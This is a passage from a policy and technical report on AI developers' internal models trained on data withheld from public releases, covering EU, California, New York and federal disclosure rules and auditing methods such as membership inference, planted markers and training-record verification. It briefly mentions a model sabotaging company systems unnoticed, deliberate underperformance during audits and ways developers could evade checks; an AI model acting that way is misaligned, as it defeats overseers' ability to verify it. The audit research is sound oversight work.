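The same recital weakens their argument by exempting models that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights aren't affected. A coding assistant could qualify, though a company might struggle to call it inessential if its engineers write most of their product with it. The recital adds that the obligations should always apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. An internal version of a leading model therefore has a fair chance of falling under the Act, while a small model like Meta's CodeCompose probably doesn't fall under it. Kwon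 and Casper say the key boundaries are untested.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines offer another argument for including the internal model. They treat everything a provider does to a model after its main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The two copies in the test case would then be versions of one model that is already on the market, and someone could argue that the published summary has to mention the code. But a main purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders find out whether a company used their work, and here the developer owns most of the data, so a regulator would have little reason to insist on that disclosure.

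### The EU's model reports

The EU's Code of Practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it send the EU's AI Office a confidential Model Report on each model with systemic risk that they place on the market. The Code binds only its signatories, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers that don't sign must show compliance with the Act in another way.

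Of the rules discussed here, the Code's Measure 7.1 comes closest to requiring the relevant disclosures. Under it, a signatory's report must describe how the signatory has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The report must also describe in general terms the model's training data and how that data differs from the data used for the signatory's other models on the market.

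In the test case, the report compares the public release with other models on the market, so it leaves out the internal model unless the argument from Recital 97 succeeds. If the argument succeeds, the internal model needs its own report, and the developer has to tell the AI Office about the code.

Kwon and Casper write that for models used only internally, European regulators mainly receive a company's general safety framework, because the Code ties Model Reports to placing a model on the market. This fits poorly with their view that most internal models in regular use count as placed on the market. A developer deciding whether to file a report gets no clear answer from their analysis and would probably choose the reading that requires less work.

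Even a required report can go out of date. Under Measure 7.6, signatories update it when a model's capabilities change materially, and they judge for themselves what is material. Suppose a developer retrains its internal model on fresh code every month, and each round adds 1.5 points on the company's own tasks. After ten months the gap has grown by 15 points, even though no single round looked important enough to report.

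### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires more detail about data but does not apply to internal models. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), a developer must publish documentation before making a generative AI system available to Californians. Among other details, the documentation must include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material.

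In the test case, the developer publishes all this for the public release. The law defines a developer as someone who makes a system "for use by members of the public", and it excludes the company's affiliates from the public. Retraining or fine-tuning can require the developer to publish new documentation, but only if it releases the retrained version to the public. The developer could train its internal model on private code every week for years without having to publish anything about that training.

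The law requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data, which could be one sign of an internal model. A company that trained its public model on examples written by an internal one would have to disclose that it used synthetic data, but not which model wrote it.

The documentation may be vague even for public systems. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law requires "high-level" information without defining the term and has no compliance mechanism.

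### State laws on internal use

California's other main AI law, SB 53, does apply to internal models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage their own risks and disclose their evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. If pretraining puts the public release in the test case over the threshold, the internal copy is over it too.

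Smaller internal models escape. Meta trained CodeCompose on its own code for four days on 128 chips. Even if each chip had managed 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is generous, the total would have been

128 × 345,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4.4 × 10²²

or less than a two-thousandth of the threshold. The public model it started from was small as well.

A developer over the threshold with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

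Neither document has to describe training data. In the test case, the developer might conclude that its internal model poses little catastrophic risk and send the state a summary saying so. The developer would mention the private code only if it thought the code affected that risk. The code arguably does, because a model trained on it may be better at sabotaging the company's systems unnoticed, but a developer could reasonably disagree or not think of this.

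Kwon and Casper give nearly the same example. A company could assess a model when staff start using it, then train it on the company's codebase and make it much better at navigating internal systems. The next quarterly summary might come weeks later and contain none of the underlying test results. Developers also decide which changes are large enough to report, and a clause about models that a company uses "extensively" inside does not define that word.

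SB 53 also requires a company to publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model, meaning when it makes the model available to a third party. Sharing a model with a few partners counts as deployment, but sharing it with an outside evaluator like METR does not. Some models classed as internal in this report therefore need a transparency report. The transparency report covers intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, but again not training data.

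The law limits access to the quarterly summaries to staff with a specific need to know and exempts the summaries from public-records requests. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers amended it to remove assessments of internal models from the public disclosures and make the summaries confidential. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance.

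SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban does little in the test case. A developer that publishes a document without mentioning withheld data, when nobody asked about it, has probably not misled anyone in the legal sense.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and later signed an overhaul that aligned the two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The developer in the test case would again send a confidential risk summary, this time to an office of the state's Department of Financial Services.

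New York adds a register of large frontier developers. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law in November. The register lists companies, but Kwon and Casper note that it does not show which internal models those companies run.

New York may be the easiest place to close the gap, because its regulator might be able to add a question about training data without a new law. The amended law, as published by the New York State Senate, has a section on rulemaking, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the regulator may consider additional reporting requirements. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency and incident reporting for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise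 Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California may eventually require more. In November 2026 it published recommendations, not yet law, for independent testing at every stage of training and for transparency about automated AI research. An independent assessor who followed the training of both copies would have a good chance of learning about the code. But the summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) doesn't mention training data, so assessors might check only the safety tests.

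### A federal bill that reaches the data itself

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy ask a covered developer for its code, model weights and training data, including data withheld from the public.

Kwon and Casper see two weaknesses in the bill. First, the main penalty for not complying is a ban on deploying the model, but the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban doesn't affect a model used only internally. Second, officials have to know that a model exists before they can request its data.

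Both weaknesses matter less in the test case. Officials would already know the developer from its public release, and the threat of a ban on its public models would give it a reason to cooperate. They could ask whether the developer has an internal version and what it trained that version on. But they would have to think to ask, because the bill does not require developers to disclose how the two versions compare.

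As of December 2026, Congress has not passed the bill. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### The gap between the rules

This is how each rule applies to the test case, assuming that both copies are above the relevant size thresholds:

| Rule | Does it apply to the internal model? | Must the developer describe the withheld data? | Who would see the description? | Status in December 2026 |
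|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | Only if it counts as placed on the market | Yes, by broad category, if the rule applies | The public | In force |
| EU Code's Model Report | Only if it counts as placed on the market | Yes, in general terms, if the rule applies | The EU's AI Office | In force for signatories |
| California AB 2013 | No | No | Nobody | In force |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | Nobody | In force |
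| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | Nobody | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Risk Evaluation Act (federal) | Arguably | Only on request | The Department of Energy | Bill |

Laws about training data mostly apply to public systems because lawmakers wrote them for copyright holders and consumers, who deal with products. Laws about internal use are meant to prevent disasters, so they require companies to assess risk. In California, a developer can comply fully with both kinds of law without telling anyone that its staff use a model trained on different data from its public one.

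### Proposals for better reporting

Charnock and colleagues propose questions for developers to answer about their internal models. One is how the internal models are related to public ones, for example whether they belong to the same family or are fine-tuned or distilled versions. In the test case, the developer could truthfully answer "a fine-tuned version of our public model", and a reader would still not know whether the fine-tuning used a decade of engineering logs or a few thousand examples of polite conversation.

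Charnock and colleagues would also have developers describe the effect of the data, by saying broadly how their internal models' capabilities diverge from those of public models "in relevant domains". This is one of four priorities they think would be useful without burdening companies much. Their example is a sudden jump in hacking ability, however, and a developer might not consider its own build system a relevant domain. They suggest reporting scores on public benchmarks too, but these can reveal little, as Gemini for Google's small lead on SWE-bench Verified shows.

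Delaney and colleagues offer a template for risk reports that would satisfy the California, New York and EU rules together. They organise it around the means, motive and opportunity that a model or a malicious employee would need to cause harm. Their definition of internal use covers both unreleased models and enhanced versions of public ones, so it includes the internal model in the test case. One of their indicators compares how much an internal model and the public models would help an insider do harm, but it measures dangerous abilities, not the data behind them.

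They also suggest that a report can usually concentrate on the most capable or riskiest internal model. This saves work, but it could leave out a specialised model that does better than the company's newest model on the company's own code, though worse on general tests. The same limit may affect a recent joint exercise that Charnock and colleagues mention, in which METR examined the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

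Kwon and Casper set out several options without recommending any. Regulators could apply the rules to any model that does important work for the company, whatever the company calls it. They could require the test results behind each quarterly summary. Or they could require developers to log every modification to an internal model and let auditors inspect the log. The log is the most likely of these options to record that a developer trained on its own code. But an auditor would still need a reason to look for that entry among thousands of others, and would have to compare it with the public model's training to see that the data was missing there.

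### Trade secrets and confidential filing

Developers have a fair objection to disclosing such data, because which data worked is often the valuable secret. If a company reported that records of its engineers' searches had added 12 points to its internal score, rivals would know to start keeping such records. AB 2013 requires far less detail than that, but xAI, the maker of Grok, sued to block it at the end of 2025, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets.

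The objection is weaker when a developer would disclose only that the data exists. Google has published the categories of internal data it used for Gemini for Google, with a sample of their proportions, and Meta has named the kinds of data it used for iCodeLlama. Rivals already know that a large developer can train on its own code and logs, so they would learn little from hearing that one more company does.

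Confidential filing addresses much of the remaining concern about disclosure. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a company may fear leaks through a security breach or a transparency law, but point out that regulators in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals already handle comparable secrets. California addresses part of this problem by exempting the quarterly summaries from public-records requests. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets from public documents, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

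Confidential disclosure to a handful of officials, however, would leave forecasters and customers who see only public releases no better informed, and an agency may not have the expertise to notice what matters. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. More experts could then read each report, but it could also leak from more places.

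Charnock and colleagues recommend a short public report, with the sensitive details in a confidential one. They would also let developers tell regulators about a model's family first and the public after a short delay. Dividing information between the public and regulators is sensible for withheld data too. The public can learn that such data exists and roughly what kind it is, while the regulator receives the amounts, methods and scores.

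Disclosures about hazardous data need more care. If a company announced that one of its internal models had trained on detailed virology, thieves would know which model to steal. Delaney and colleagues recommend a confidential annex for information that could help malicious insiders, and these disclosures belong there.

### A minimal disclosure item

A short addition to the quarterly summaries in California and New York would cover the test case:

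> For each internal model that more than 100 staff use, or that helps to train or test other models, name the most similar public release and state whether the two share a checkpoint. List the kinds of data used to train the internal model but not that release, with the approximate amount and the stage of training. If there is no such data, say so. Give both models' scores on the same sample of the developer's own tasks, with the same tools and number of attempts.

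The developer in the test case would have to name its public release, report the shared checkpoint, and list its source code and engineering logs. It would publish the kinds of data and send everything else only to the regulator.

The last sentence of the item is important because it would require a company with no withheld data to write "none". At present, a company that says nothing about withheld data may have none, or may not have to mention it. Writing "none" would be a statement of fact, and the regulator could hold the company responsible if it were false. For this, lawmakers would need to extend SB 53's ban on false statements, which now covers only catastrophic risk and a company's compliance with its own framework. Whether an auditor could check the answer is a separate, technical problem.

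The scores show how much the datasets helped, which a list of datasets does not. Testing both models with the same tools and number of attempts keeps differences in those conditions from affecting the comparison. A newer or larger internal model would still differ from its public counterpart in other ways, so the scores would isolate the effect of the data only for closely matched models like those in the test case.

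The threshold of 100 staff is arbitrary, but some threshold is necessary because developers make many experimental versions of each model, and reporting every one would make the important ones hard to find. Kwon and Casper note that rules based on what a model does are well targeted but hard to verify, while numerical limits are easier to verify but can include the wrong models. The draft has one rule of each kind, so a developer must report a model that trains its successors even if only a small team uses it.

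A threshold based on the amount of data would work less well. The Allen Institute's mid-training stage for Olmo 3 used less than 2% as many tokens as its pretraining, so a rule that exempted anything below 5% would not have covered it.

Google could answer most of the item with information Kini and colleagues have already published: the public counterpart, the starting checkpoint, and the kinds and amount of data. Only the actual scores are missing, because the paper reports ratios, and the scores would go to the regulator in any case.

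But Google published all this voluntarily, eight months after its trial of the model, and by then a newer generation of Gemini was in use. Charnock and colleagues propose a report whenever a company's internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. On that schedule, a regulator would have known about Gemini for Google while it was still being compared with Google's public model at the time.

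## How an auditor could detect withheld training data

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that none of its internal models was trained on data that its public release lacks. To check this, an auditor must find out whether company data went into an internal model and whether the same data stayed out of the public one. How much she can learn depends on what the company shows her, willingly or under a legal duty. The test case is the same one used for the disclosure rules, in which the company starts with two copies of one checkpoint and trains only the staff's copy on its code and logs.

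### Public access only

Without the company's cooperation, an auditor can collect what its people have made public. She searches papers, engineering blogs, job advertisements and former employees' accounts for mentions of a model that outsiders can't use, and notes whether the person making each claim was in a position to know. Outsiders know about Gemini for Google mainly because its builders wrote about it. Kini and colleagues' paper has 18 authors, one of whom had moved to Meta by the time it appeared, so knowledge of such a project can spread. A job advertisement for someone to prepare internal code for training would be a useful lead, but it would show only that the company planned to train on that code.

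This method fails when nobody talks, since silence doesn't show that there is no such model.

Testing the public release doesn't help, because one model's answers carry no information about what a different model learned from. Let θ₀ be the weights of the shared checkpoint. Then

θ_pub = Train(θ₀, D_pub)

θ_int = Train(θ₀, D_pub + D_withheld)

The public release's answers depend on its weights, θ_pub, which are the same whether or not the developer ever computed θ_int, so any test result is equally likely in both cases. The exception is when the developer trained the public release on the internal model's outputs, which could have passed on traces of the withheld data. Otherwise, an auditor can learn at most from the public release whether that release was itself trained on the company's code.

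### Testing whether two models differ

If the company lets the auditor send prompts to both models, she can test whether they are the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames this kind of question as a choice between two hypotheses, which in this case are

H₀: θ_int = θ_pub

H₁: θ_int ≠ θ_pub

She sends the same prompts to both and compares the answers. If the developer's interface reports token probabilities, she may need very little text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities of a single output token after one short prompt, on the reasoning that fine-tuning typically changes all of a model's weights.

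An auditor can also identify a model from plain text. *Forty Questions* (2026) does this with one-word answers, using the unusual choices that a model keeps repeating, such as "petrichor" where most models answer "lavender". Ten well-chosen questions, asked twice each, identified the exact model 81% of the time. In a check of 96 services, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer.

These tests reveal little about withheld data, because the auditor already expects the two models to differ and the result doesn't show why they do. *Log Probability Tracking* doesn't try to distinguish a change in training from a change in the system prompt or the hardware. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which changing the serving software changed a model's output even though the weights stayed the same.

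An auditor can check that the developer has given her the right model by putting the same questions to it and to the model in an engineer's code editor, and seeing whether the answers match. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest developer might recognise unusual test questions and send them to a different model. Test questions that look like ordinary engineering requests would be harder to spot.

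### Testing whether a model has seen particular files

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training set. The simplest version treats a low loss on the text as a sign that it was. With access to both models' token probabilities, an auditor can compare them on a company file x:

m(x) = log P_int(x) − log P_pub(x)

If the internal model assigns the file a much higher probability than the public model does, it was probably trained on that file or on similar ones. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also uses a reference model when testing fine-tuned models, and requires only one pass through each model per text. A public release made from the same checkpoint as the internal model would be an unusually good reference because the two models share most of their training.

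Membership inference works poorly on single texts. Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a test scores a random training text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six published methods on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none did significantly better than guessing. Its seen and unseen texts came from before and after a saved checkpoint in a single shuffled training set, so they were of the same kind.

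Many earlier studies compared older texts with newer ones, which can be told apart without the model. On one such benchmark, a classifier that only counted words recognised 94.7% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. An auditor who compared a company's old code with its new code would risk mistaking differences in age for evidence that the model was trained on the old code.

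Another method does better, but it requires training many reference models, which no auditor could afford to do at the scale of a leading model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained 128 reference models for each attack, and the AUC still stayed below 0.7 when the target model had seen its data once. When they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. They also found that texts seen later in training tended to be easier to detect. Both findings suggest that private code added in mid-training might be easier to detect than ordinary web text, especially if the developer repeats it.

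*What Really is a Member?* (2025) argues that a high score shows only that the model trained on something close to the text, not necessarily on the text itself. This is a serious problem for an author trying to prove that a company used her book, but less so for an auditor, because anything very close to a company's private file probably came from the same company. The auditor should leave out files copied from open-source projects, because both models may have trained on them.

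### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference combines the weak signals from many texts. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposed it for language models, and *Excess Separability* (2026) describes it as a much easier statistical problem than testing one text at a time. The auditor scores a sample of texts that the model may have seen and a sample of similar texts that it can't have seen, and tests whether the average scores differ.

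Suppose the AUC for a single file is only 0.55. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two averages differ by about 0.178 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, she needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.178² ≈ 500

files in each sample, provided that the files are independent of each other. A large company has far more than that.

Finding suitable unseen files is the difficult part. If the developer trained on everything it had up to a certain date, all the unseen files are newer and may use different libraries. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports five comparisons of blog posts, and in each one the test wrongly indicated that a model had trained on texts it had never seen, because the comparison texts were of a slightly different kind. Using m(x) instead of the internal model's loss alone should remove some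 of this error, since newer code is unfamiliar to the public model too.

The test can also go wrong when another dataset closely resembles the one in question. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) reports 100% accuracy when the datasets came from different distributions. When they came from the same distribution, its method wrongly flagged 2 of 20 models that had not been trained on the dataset in question in one test, and 3 of 20 in another.

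Dataset inference was also designed for disputes in which an author or publisher holds the texts and suspects a developer of using them. In an audit for withheld data, the developer owns the texts, so the auditor has to get her sample from the company she is auditing.

### Planting marker texts

An auditor who arrives before training starts can plant evidence for herself. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a method that inserts random strings into documents and later tests whether a model prefers them to other random strings. For example, she could generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random and put it in comments across the company's repository, where it can't break any code. After training, she asks each model how probable it finds each of the 1,000. A model that has never seen the planted string would rank it first with probability

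1 / 1,000 = 0.1%

so a first place is strong evidence that the model trained on files containing it. Some other planted texts, such as "copyright traps", give no comparable guarantee against false accusations.

Planted marker strings can also help an auditor test whether a developer trained its internal model on a repository and withheld that repository from the public model. If the marker ranks first in the internal model and 430th in the public one, the developer very probably did both. But the public model's result is weaker evidence, because a model can be trained on a string without memorizing it.

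*LexiMark* (2025) hides its markers by replacing words in the text, and obtained significant results with as few as six records per group. But it tested a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, and a few markers might leave no trace in a model trained on a trillion tokens. Software that removes duplicate passages could delete the markers, as could an engineer tidying up odd comments. The people preparing the training data must not know what to look for, so the auditor needs a few trusted insiders to help place the markers. This method doesn't work for a model that has already finished training.

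### Comparing gaps on private and public tasks

An auditor can measure the advantage that private data should give, instead of looking for traces of particular files. A newer or larger model should do better on most programming tasks, but a model trained on a company's code should have an extra lead on that company's tasks.

She takes private tasks from the company's recent work and matches them with public tasks in the same programming languages and of similar length and difficulty. Both models attempt both sets with the same tools and the same number of attempts, without retrieval. These scores are invented:

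| Tasks | Internal model | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 72% | 60% | 12 points |
| Public | 63% | 60% | 3 points |

The excess is

(72 − 60) − (63 − 60) = 9 points

The internal model's 3-point lead on public tasks is an estimate of how much better it is in general, so something else must explain the other 9 points.

Small gaps take many tasks to measure. To have 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) at the 5% significance level, the number of tasks per model is

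n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' success rates. Telling 63% from 60% therefore takes

7.84 × (0.63 × 0.37 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.03² ≈ 4,100

tasks per model. Telling 72% from 60% takes only about 240. Fortunately, the auditor doesn't need to measure the 3-point gap precisely to detect a 9-point excess. Adding the variances of all four scores and dividing by 0.09² instead gives just under 900 tasks of each kind.

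These numbers assume that each model gets its own random selection of tasks. Running both models on the same tasks is more efficient, because tasks that are easy or hard for both then cancel out. Let b be the share of tasks that only the internal model solves and c the share that only the public release solves. The gap is b − c, and the number of tasks needed falls to

n = 7.84 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

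If b is 8% and c is 5%, the gap is still 3 points, but measuring it takes about 1,100 tasks instead of 4,100. If b is 16% and c is 4% on the private tasks, the auditor can detect the 9-point excess with about 300 tasks of each kind. She would need more tasks if many came from the same project, since a model that fails one is likely to fail the others.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much as their number. On fixed benchmarks, this design might have missed the advantage of Gemini for Google, an internal model that led ordinary Gemini by about 5% on both Google's own software tasks and SWE-bench Verified. If ordinary Gemini had solved 60% of the tasks in each set, the internal model would have solved 63%, and the excess would have been zero. The internal model's larger advantages appeared in daily work, so an auditor should choose long tasks that depend on details such as internal build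 rules, then build and run the resulting code.

If the internal model's lead over the public release is larger on private tasks than on public ones, that doesn't prove the developer withheld data. The internal model may be stronger in general and so better at working out unfamiliar libraries, which would help it more on private tasks. The auditor can check this by running another company's strong downloadable model on the developer's computers. If that model leads the public release on public tasks but has no extra lead on private ones, general strength is a less likely explanation. The developer could also cheat by making the internal model perform badly during the test. It could also supply private tasks that need no private knowledge, so the auditor should choose the tasks herself.

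### Checking the training records

The methods so far infer the training data from a model's behaviour. An auditor with access to the training records can check the data directly, if she can establish that the records are genuine. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this problem "proof of training data". Its protocol requires the developer to hand over the data, the training code and the checkpoints saved during training, and assumes that the auditor will keep them secret.

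Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the document. The developer then combines the hashes into a random seed:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

where H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, ∘ joins codes together and r is a random number that the developer chooses. The seed fixes both the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one bit of one document would produce a completely different order, so a developer can't easily invent a second dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

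During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records which documents the model trained on between them. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger for these records. Each entry lists the documents used in a step and a code for the resulting weights. It also includes the previous entry's hash, so altering one entry invalidates all later ones.

The auditor then tests the record. A model's loss is unusually low on text it has just seen, so she can check with a small sample whether each checkpoint remembers the documents that supposedly came right before it. For stronger evidence, she picks some segments at random, starts from the earlier checkpoint and repeats the training. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measure the mismatch as

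e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w is the earlier checkpoint, w′ the later one in the record, and ŵ the weights she gets by repeating the training. An honest segment gives a value near zero. If the developer skipped the training and recorded the same weights twice, e is 1.

If a share f of the segments is false and the auditor checks k of them, the developer gets away with it with probability of at most

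(1 − f)ᵏ

If a tenth of the segments are false, checking 29 segments catches the developer 95% of the time. Rare changes are much harder to find. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) calculate in *ReplayAudit* that checking 10 of 200 steps has a 41% chance of finding at least one of ten altered steps, but only a 5% chance of finding a single altered step. The developer has to commit to the whole record before it learns which segments the auditor will check.

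Xia and colleagues tried to save work by focusing on training steps whose recorded statistics looked unusual. In one test, this cut audit time by 49% when the deviation was a changed learning rate. When the deviation was skipped updates that looked normal, it made the audit 38% slower than purely random checks.

Different chips can get slightly different results from the same calculation because they add numbers in different orders and round differently. Choi's team allows for small mismatches, which leaves a little room for cheating. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removes the mismatches by fixing the order of every operation, so anyone can repeat any step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same result. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reduces the work of checking by dividing training into blocks of layers and steps, any of which an auditor can recompute separately.

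These methods work, but so far only on models much smaller than the leading ones:

| Method | Largest model in the main tests | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 124 million parameters | As little as 1.3% of training compute, before repeating any segments |
| Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues | 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times the time of one retraining, mostly for the auditor's own comparison run |
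| Xia and colleagues | 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning only | Training 13% to 50% slower for a model of 7 billion parameters |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion parameters | Training about five times slower |

An auditor could instead ask for a cryptographic proof about the finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes how a developer can prove a model's performance on texts the auditor chooses, without revealing the weights. The developer must commit to the model first. The proof could show that an internal model predicts company code unusually well, but not how it learned to do so.

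### How omitted data could escape

A developer could hand over a genuine record of the wrong model. In the test case, the records of the public release would pass every check, since the developer did train it as described. The developer could also supply an accurate record of the internal model's training that ends just before the private training. Nguyen and Dagher's team notes a similar weakness in its own method, since someone could submit segments from one run and the finished model from another. To catch this, the auditor should check that each segment starts where the last one ended, and that the final weights are those of the submitted model. For an internal model, the auditor should take the hash of the final weights from the servers that staff use.

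The auditor should check the start of the record just as carefully. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could train on a private dataset first and then on the declared one. In the test case, the record should trace the internal model back to the checkpoint it shares with the public release, and from there to random starting weights.

A hash also doesn't reveal where a document came from. A developer could commit to every file honestly but label its own code "licensed software", so the auditor has to open some of the files and look for internal names. If company code makes up 10% of the data, reading 29 random documents gives her a 95% chance of finding some. If it makes up 1%, she needs to read 299 for the same chance. She could easily find Google's trillion tokens this way.

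Small additions are more likely to go undetected. When Choi's team secretly added 5% of unreported code to one segment of a training run, their memory test missed it, because an auditor can't test for documents she doesn't know about. But the weights had moved further than usual in that segment, and repeating the segment's training exposed the addition. The team concedes that a modest amount of data in a few segments could go undetected. Their protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its training data as it goes. A developer that used its own repository only for reinforcement learning tasks could avoid the checks.

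### Reconciling the records with computing logs

Computing logs can reveal a training run that is missing from the records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes monitoring computing power to verify rules about large training runs. The auditor adds up the computation the declared runs needed and compares the total with the amount the company's chips performed.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and the developer secretly trains it on a trillion tokens of private data. That takes

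6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³

operations. A chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 17,400 days, so 1,000 chips would be busy for more than two weeks. An auditor could reasonably ask what they were doing.

Smaller training runs are hard to find among the other jobs in the logs. A cluster of 100,000 similar chips would finish Meta's four-day training run for CodeCompose in under eight minutes. The logs also don't cover chips the company rented elsewhere, so the auditor would have to know to ask for those records too.

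### Interviews, documents and whistleblowers

Interviews are an easy way to learn that a model exists. The auditor should talk to managers, the engineers who prepare training data, and the people who run the servers, and she should choose some of the interviewees herself. She should ask specifically which models staff can use that customers can't, which checkpoint each one started from, and what data it has been trained on since. A broader question, such as "Do you train on proprietary data?", leaves room for argument about what counts as training or proprietary.

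An auditor can use internal documents to confirm the answers. A project like Gemini for Google produces many, including records of the small trial runs the team used to choose its data mixture and the test examples it kept out of training. It may also produce legal reviews of whether the company could use its employees' logs. Staff wrote these documents for their own work, so they are harder to fake than a report written for a regulator, although the company may still choose which ones to hand over.

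METR's reviews of Anthropic already combine documents with questions in this way. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer's own reports are hard to verify without access to its internal models and systems. But they think developers have little incentive to mislead, because their written statements could later be used against them. Keeping reviews confidential can also make a company more open.

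Whistleblower channels matter most when a company has decided not to answer an auditor honestly. Many employees at an AI developer would notice an undisclosed model because they would use it every day, but most would not know what data it was trained on. The people who prepared the data would know. OpenAI has a policy on how its employees can raise concerns, but an auditor also needs a channel outside the company. An employee's report may be mistaken or out of date, so the auditor should treat it as a reason to look for a particular model or dataset.

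### Which combination would catch the test case

If a developer has merely not mentioned its internal model, interviews and documents would probably be enough to detect withheld data. The auditor asks for a list of the models that staff use, finds one that customers can't get, and compares the description of its training data with that of the public release. She can then estimate how much the withheld data helped by comparing the two models on private and public tasks.

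Withheld data is harder to detect if the developer lies, and query access alone is unlikely to prove that data was withheld. The task comparison could raise a strong suspicion, but the developer could attribute the excess performance to a better general model. Membership tests are too weak to show whether a single file was used in training, and the developer controls the files that dataset inference needs. Markers would be better evidence if the auditor had planted them before training.

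The most reliable combination of methods is to identify the model from the servers that staff use, trace its weights back to the checkpoint it shares with the public release, and account for all the training in between. The auditor repeats randomly chosen segments of that training and reads a sample of the documents. The auditor also checks the public release's records in the same way, to show that the company's code is missing from them. To hide training on a large amount of its own code, a developer would then have to forge a long record that passes random checks, and computing logs would make it harder to hide the run entirely. But no one has yet shown that such records can be checked at the scale of a leading model, and few developers are likely to have kept them in the form needed.

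All of these checks could still miss a small model trained in a few days for one research team. It might never appear on the list of models, and its training would hardly show in the logs. The auditor would probably learn of it only if someone on the team told her.
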